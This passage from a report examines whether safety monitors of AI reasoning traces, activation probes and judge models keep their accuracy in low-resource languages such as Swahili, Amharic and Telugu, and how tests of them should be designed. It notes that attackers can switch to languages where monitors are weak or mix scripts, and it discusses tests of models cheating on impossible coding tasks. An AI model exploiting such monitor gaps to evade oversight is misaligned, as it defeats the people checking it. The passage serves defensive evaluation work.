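Aziz and colleagues combined activations from ten high-resource languages into one direction and used it to score prompts in other languages, including Yoruba, Swahili and Amharic. The main change in low-resource languages was that harmful prompts scored lower than they did in high-resource ones. AUROC stayed far above chance even in the weakest cases, and one or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless prompts were often enough to find a better threshold.

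For Gemma and Qwen, examples from one low-resource language often helped in another. For Llama, a classifier given examples from the test language had an average F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.63 when the examples came from a different low-resource language.

Balani and Panda argue that this success depends on easy harmless prompts. They trained probes on English and tested them in nine other languages. In one condition, the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions unrelated to the harmful ones. In the other, they used XSTest, whose safe prompts resemble unsafe ones. (Asking how to kill a Python process, for example, is an ordinary programming question.) These are some of the AUROC values:

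| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary prompts | Qwen2.5-7B, XSTest | Aya-Expanse-8B, ordinary prompts | Aya-Expanse-8B, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

The probe seems to transfer almost perfectly when tested with ordinary harmless prompts, but on XSTest it does little better than chance in Amharic. No threshold can fix this, because the harmful and harmless prompts get nearly the same scores.

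The XSTest condition is closer to what a trace monitor faces, since traces that lead to a proper refusal often describe the danger too.

Poor translation may explain part of the drop, since a word like "kill" may not have the same double meaning in Amharic. But Qwen's AUROC fell by 0.21 in Telugu, 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese, even though the three languages had similar chrF scores. Splitting words into many tokens may also contribute. Once Balani and Panda accounted for both translation quality and token splitting, the effect of resource level was no longer statistically significant, though nine languages are too few to rule out an effect. The paper also describes XSTest's unsafe prompts as safe requests at one point, so the result needs independent replication.

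In *Minionese* (2026), probes separated harmful prompts from harmless ones well in most languages, and less well only in those with the least text.

Probes for other purposes also lose accuracy outside English. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) tested classifiers that use a model's internal signals to detect false answers. On questions about capital cities, training one type of detector only on English reduced its average AUROC by more than 29% in Hindi and 34% in Urdu. AUROC also fell by more than 19% in German, a high-resource language, so lack of text can't be the only cause. Training on all the languages together gave results close to those from training on each language separately.

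*Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to predict whether a model would solve a maths problem. Probes trained in English still ranked problems usefully in nine other languages, including Swahili and Telugu, but their probabilities became less accurate. Spreading the same number of training examples over ten languages reduced the average error in those probabilities by 38% to 69%, depending on the model. A developer might therefore improve a safety probe by translating some of its English training examples instead of collecting more.

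All of these transfer tests read activations from prompts or questions, whereas Chan and colleagues' probe reads them from English traces. If a model answers a Swahili prompt by reasoning in English, that probe might transfer better than these results suggest. Testing this would require Swahili prompts, the model's own traces, and reliable labels for its responses.

### Choosing and combining methods

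The methods need different data and different access to the model:

| Method | Data needed | Access needed | Evidence in low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | A good translation system and some checked examples | Text | Round trips through Swahili and Amharic lose more than those through Spanish |
| Multilingual classifier | Labelled text in several languages | Text | CREST scores near its English level on translated prompts, but many classifiers do badly in *AfriGuard* |
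| Activation probe | Labelled examples, preferably in several languages | The model's activations | Probes separate harmful prompts well from ordinary ones, but much less well from harmless look-alikes |

A company that uses another developer's model through an online service usually can't read the model's activations, so it has to rely on text. A developer with full access can run a probe with little extra computation, because the model already produces the activations. *OMNIGUARD* (2025) uses these activations to classify prompts without a separate safety model, and reports an average accuracy of 86.2% across 53 languages. But activations differ between models, so a developer has to train a new probe for each model.

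Detection also depends on how a developer combines the methods. OpenAI runs activation probes before its reviewer models read the text. If a probe decides which traces the reviewers see, the overall detection rate is the probe's rate multiplied by the reviewers' rate on the traces they receive. For example, if the probe forwards 60% of unsafe Yoruba cases and the reviewers catch 90% of those, the system detects only 54% overall.

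Monitoring works better when two methods run side by side and a trace is flagged if either one detects a problem. If one method detects 60% of unsafe cases, the other detects 70% and their mistakes are independent, together they detect 88%. If each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the combined rate rises to almost 10%. Translation and a multilingual classifier are unlikely to make independent mistakes, because both miss whatever the trace leaves out. A probe, if it works in the language at all, is more likely to catch what a text monitor misses.

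## How far English test results apply to other languages

If a monitor flags 950 of 1,000 unsafe runs in an English test, its developer can expect it to catch about 95% of similar unsafe runs in English, as long as the model, the monitor and the threshold stay the same. To expect 95% in Swahili too, the developer has to assume that changing the language doesn't affect any step between the model's reasoning and the monitor's decision.

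### What has to stay the same

A monitor that reads only the trace can detect an unsafe run if the trace is readable, contains evidence of the unsafe behaviour and scores above the threshold. Leaving lucky flags aside,

detection rate = r × e × f

where r is the share of unsafe runs with a readable trace, e is the share of those traces that contain evidence, and f is the share of traces with evidence that the monitor flags. In English, values of 99%, 98% and 98% give a detection rate of 95%. In Swahili, values of 85%, 85% and 83% would give 60%. No single loss is dramatic, but together they make the monitor miss eight times as many cases.

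Testing only one step would show just part of this. For example, if the developer translated the English traces into Swahili and gave them to the monitor, only f would change, and detection would fall to about 80%.

The English test must also contain the kinds of unsafe behaviour that occur in the other language. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) that the same response can be low-risk in one country and a real help to an attacker in another with weaker controls on biological materials. A monitor that applies one definition of harm everywhere could miss the dangerous case even if it understood the language perfectly.

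English test results apply more easily to other languages when the model reasons in English regardless of the prompt's language. The monitor may still need to interpret a prompt and response in another language, such as Swahili.

### How an average hides a weak language

Suppose 95% of unsafe cases are in English, where a monitor detects 95% of them, and 5% are in other languages, where it detects 60%. The overall detection rate is

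0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 60% = 93.25%

The monitor misses 675 of 10,000 unsafe cases, so its overall detection rate is 93.25%, less than two points below its English rate of 95%. But 200 of those misses are among the 500 cases in other languages, which make up 5% of the cases and about 30% of the misses. Even if the monitor detected nothing outside English, its overall rate would be 90.25%.

The weights in this average are shares of unsafe cases, which can differ from shares of traffic. Mustafa and Wu cite a finding that models produced harmful output about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. At that ratio, languages with 5% of the traffic would account for about 14% of the unsafe cases, and overall detection would fall to about 90%. But the ratio varies by model, and Grok was least safe in English.

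An attacker who learns that the monitor is weak in Swahili can switch to it and face a detection rate of 60%, however rare Swahili is in ordinary traffic. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum recommends covering more languages in jailbreak tests than ordinary use would justify. Its brief also describes attacks that mix languages in one prompt or write a language in a different script. A table with one row per language would leave these attacks out.

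Reporting the worst language's score alongside the average would expose these gaps, but small samples can also produce apparent gaps by chance. If a monitor's true detection rate were 90% in each of 20 languages and a developer tested 50 cases in each, the lowest score would typically be about 82%.

### How many cases a test needs

In Madhusudhanan's small study, the stated intentions revealed all three successful attacks that had readable traces. Three detections in three attacks give an exact 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 100%. The lower end is the detection rate p at which three detections in a row would still happen 2.5% of the time:

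p³ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.29

Larger samples narrow the interval slowly:

| Unsafe cases detected | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 70% |
| 90 of 100 | 82% to 95% |
| 95 of 100 | 89% to 98% |

With 100 unsafe cases in each language, a developer can tell a detection rate of 95% from one of 60%, but not reliably from one of 90%. To have an 80% chance of finding the smaller difference, the developer would need about 435 unsafe cases in each language. If the model misbehaves in one run out of ten, that means about 4,350 runs per language.

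These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Ten runs of each of ten scenarios give 100 results but cover only ten situations. A monitor that misunderstands one Swahili phrase might miss all ten runs of the scenario that contains it.

### Joint tests by government institutes

The closest public equivalent to a test comparing monitors across languages is a 2025 exercise by a network of government AI institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the work, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025).

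The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, and native speakers checked the translations. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable, and people labelled the same responses. The judge disagreed with the human labels on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin Chinese. The disagreement rate was 5% or less in four languages, including Swahili, so it didn't simply rise as text in a language became scarcer.

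Responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information were the most common cause of disagreement. The judge often accepted them.

English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy prompts, the share of English responses that were acceptable was lower than the share in the best other language, by about 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other.

This exercise covered only responses. The network had run a third exercise by July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), and part of it came closer to testing trace monitors. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had two models act as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks involved fraud or leaks of sensitive information. The agents wrote out their reasoning before each use of a tool,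 and two judge models read the whole record, including that reasoning.

One judge disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language. The other judge, whose developer claims support only for English, disagreed on 23% to 41%. Both generally disagreed most in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. They were usually more lenient than the annotators, but stricter in Mandarin Chinese. In one task, the user asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as benign.

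These disagreement rates combine missed failures with false alarms, so they don't give a detection rate. Suppose annotators fail 65 of 100 records and pass the other 35, and a judge disagrees with them on 30. If all 30 are failures that the judge passed, its detection rate is 54%. If it passed only 5 failures and wrongly failed 25 good records, its detection rate is 92% and its false-alarm rate is 71%. Since the judges were usually too lenient, missed failures probably made up most of the disagreement. But some of those failures may not have been dangerous, because the annotators' "fail" label also covered cases such as refusing a harmless task.

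The organisers also machine-translated the judges' instructions into the language of each task, so a bad result in Telugu could come from either the record or the instructions. One agent's output was almost always in the language of the task, but the other's was only about half the time on Telugu tasks.

Different institutes labelled different languages, and some annotators were more willing than others to mark a difficult case as "not applicable", which removed it from the disagreement rate. Part of the gap between languages may therefore come from differences between the annotators. Each result also comes from a single run.

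### Designing a sound test

A better test would start with the same scenarios in every language, so that a lower detection rate in Swahili couldn't come from harder scenarios. Native speakers should check that each translation is as harmful and as natural as the original, because automatic checks miss basic failures. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, 1.2% of the audited translations were still in English, although they had passed the format checks.

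Testers also need to count the translations that fail. In that project's sets of conversations and jailbreaks, 978 of 6,820 translations (14%) failed validation, and repeated repairs reduced the number to four. Dropping the failures instead could have made the translated test milder than the English one, since translation models sometimes refuse to translate harmful text.

Testing agents in another language requires translating their tools as well as the prompts. Seah and colleagues found that translation sometimes changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, and such inconsistencies made some tools fail. An agent can't complete a harmful task with a broken tool, so a translation mistake can look like good behaviour.

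Translated items cover only harms that were first described in the source language. A test therefore also needs items that native speakers write from scratch, with results that are reported separately because these items have no English counterpart. Local law can also change what a translated item tests. Vij and colleagues describe a Cantonese prompt about the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The reviewers judged the responses under Canadian law, and the copyright had expired in Canada, so the prompt no longer tested whether a model would help to infringe it.

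The tester should fix the reasoning language, check that the model keeps to it, and change one language at a time. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, from Mozilla.ai, is a useful example of how to test the monitor. It used guardrails to score responses to English and Farsi prompts, each under both an English policy and a Farsi one. The two policies mean the same thing, so if a response scores differently under them, the difference comes from the language of the policy. Repeating the test with two reasoning languages would give eight combinations. The combination that matches actual use matters most, and the others help to locate the cause of a failure.

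Evaluators need to count missing traces separately. Suppose 35 of 100 unsafe Yoruba runs have a readable trace and the monitor flags 30 of them. It detects 86% of the unsafe runs it can read but only 30% of all unsafe runs. The developer could raise detection to 95% by also blocking every run without a readable trace. But if traces are missing equally often from harmless runs, this rule would block 65% of the harmless runs too.

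The test results should include each language's detection rate and false-alarm rate at the threshold in use, because scores can shift between languages. If the developer then adjusts the thresholds, they need fresh cases to measure the new rates, because the adjusted thresholds may fit chance patterns in a small sample.

All these rates measure the monitor against human labels. At least two fluent speakers should label each case without seeing the monitor's verdict. If every annotator also labels a shared set of English cases, the tester can see whether the Telugu annotators are stricter than the French ones.

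The monitor should also have to work out what kind of request it is dealing with. In the institutes' third exercise, the judges had to decide whether a task was malicious before assessing the agent. France's institute tried a version without this step because the testers already knew the answer. That is sensible for scoring a benchmark, but a monitor in use doesn't know in advance whether a user is malicious.

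### Running OpenAI's evaluations in other languages

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI divide their monitorability evaluations into three types: intervention, process and outcome-property. OpenAI has released some of the evaluations, which outside researchers could adapt to other languages.

An intervention evaluation changes the prompt and tests whether the monitor can tell from the trace that the change affected the answer. Guan and colleagues run each question many times with and without a hint. Suppose a model chooses B in 30% of runs without the hint and 60% with it. At least half of the B answers given with the hint are due to it, although nobody can tell which ones. The monitor gets full credit for detection if it reports that the hint was used in at least half of the traces for those B answers.

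This comparison also accounts for answers that match the hint by chance, which would help in Yoruba. However, Guan and colleagues discard questions on which the hint has little effect, and a hint that sways a model in English may not do so in Yoruba. The two languages could therefore end up with different sets of questions. A fair comparison would use only the questions kept in both languages and report how many were discarded in each.

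A process evaluation uses problems that a model can solve in only a few known ways. If the answer is right, the model must have used one of them, and the monitor has to find it in the trace. For example, the model might be told to start with 6, halve each even number, triple each odd number and add 1, and count the steps it takes to reach 1. A correct solution normally passes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2.

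A process evaluation is hard to use where the model reasons poorly, because only correct answers count. With Swahili questions and traces, Qwen2.5-7B would leave one usable problem out of the 500 in MATH-500, and Gemma3-12B would leave about 200. Problems that depend on numbers also make a monitor look better at Swahili than it is, since it can recognise the numbers without understanding the words around them. Problems with verbal steps would be a better test. A wrong answer doesn't show which route the model tried, so a process evaluation can't measure false alarms.

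In an outcome-property evaluation, the monitor has to detect something that testers can establish from the model's output or actions. The coding tasks with no honest solution are an example. Guan and colleagues create these tasks by setting a limit on running time or code length far below what a reference solution needs.

These tasks are the easiest of OpenAI's evaluations to adapt to other languages. A tester can translate the task description, leave the code and tests unchanged, and check the results in every language with the same program. The tasks are also the closest to a safety monitor's job, because they concern misbehaviour rather than whether a hint influenced the model or how it reached an answer. To measure false alarms, the tester can add versions of the tasks with limits that the model can meet honestly.

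The labels still need human checks, because a strong model can sometimes write a solution short enough to meet an "impossible" limit, which the test would wrongly count as cheating. If the model programs worse when it reasons in Swahili, it will find fewer of these honest solutions, and the Swahili labels will be more accurate than the English ones. The measured detection rate could then be higher in Swahili even if the monitor read both languages equally well.

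### What developers publish

Industry guidance on multilingual testing is more detailed than the published results. In a brief, the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to validate judge models separately in each language and cultural context. It also recommends reporting results by language, harm category and attack method, along with how often human raters disagreed. The Forum suggests testing the model and the finished product separately, because it is unclear whether safety failures outside English come from the model, the classifiers around it or both. The brief doesn't give detection rates of its own.

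OpenAI has published scores by language for gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that classify text according to a safety policy. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model scored on MMMLU 84.4% in French and 80.2% in Bengali. But MMMLU tests general knowledge, so these scores don't measure how much unsafe text the model would miss in Bengali.

No known 2026 system card includes a trace monitor's results by language. This is weak evidence that none exists, because developers publish many long documents and may also run tests they don't publish.

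### Errors in both directions

English results overstate how well a monitor performs in another language if, compared with English, the monitor scores harmful text in that language more favourably or traces are missing more often.

Resck and colleagues found that small models relied more on their traces for knowledge questions in languages with less text, so English results may understate how informative traces are for such questions in those languages. But they didn't test a monitor, so it is unknown whether greater reliance makes unsafe behaviour easier to detect.

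The two errors can cancel out. Suppose every unsafe run has a readable trace. In English, 80% of these traces contain evidence and the monitor flags 95% of those, so it detects 76% of unsafe runs. In Swahili, the model needs its written reasoning more, so 90% of the traces contain evidence, but the monitor flags only 85% of those. It therefore detects 76.5% of unsafe runs, and the developer might conclude that the language makes no difference. If a newer model knows more facts in Swahili and needs its trace less, the share with evidence could fall to 80%, and the same monitor would detect only 68%.
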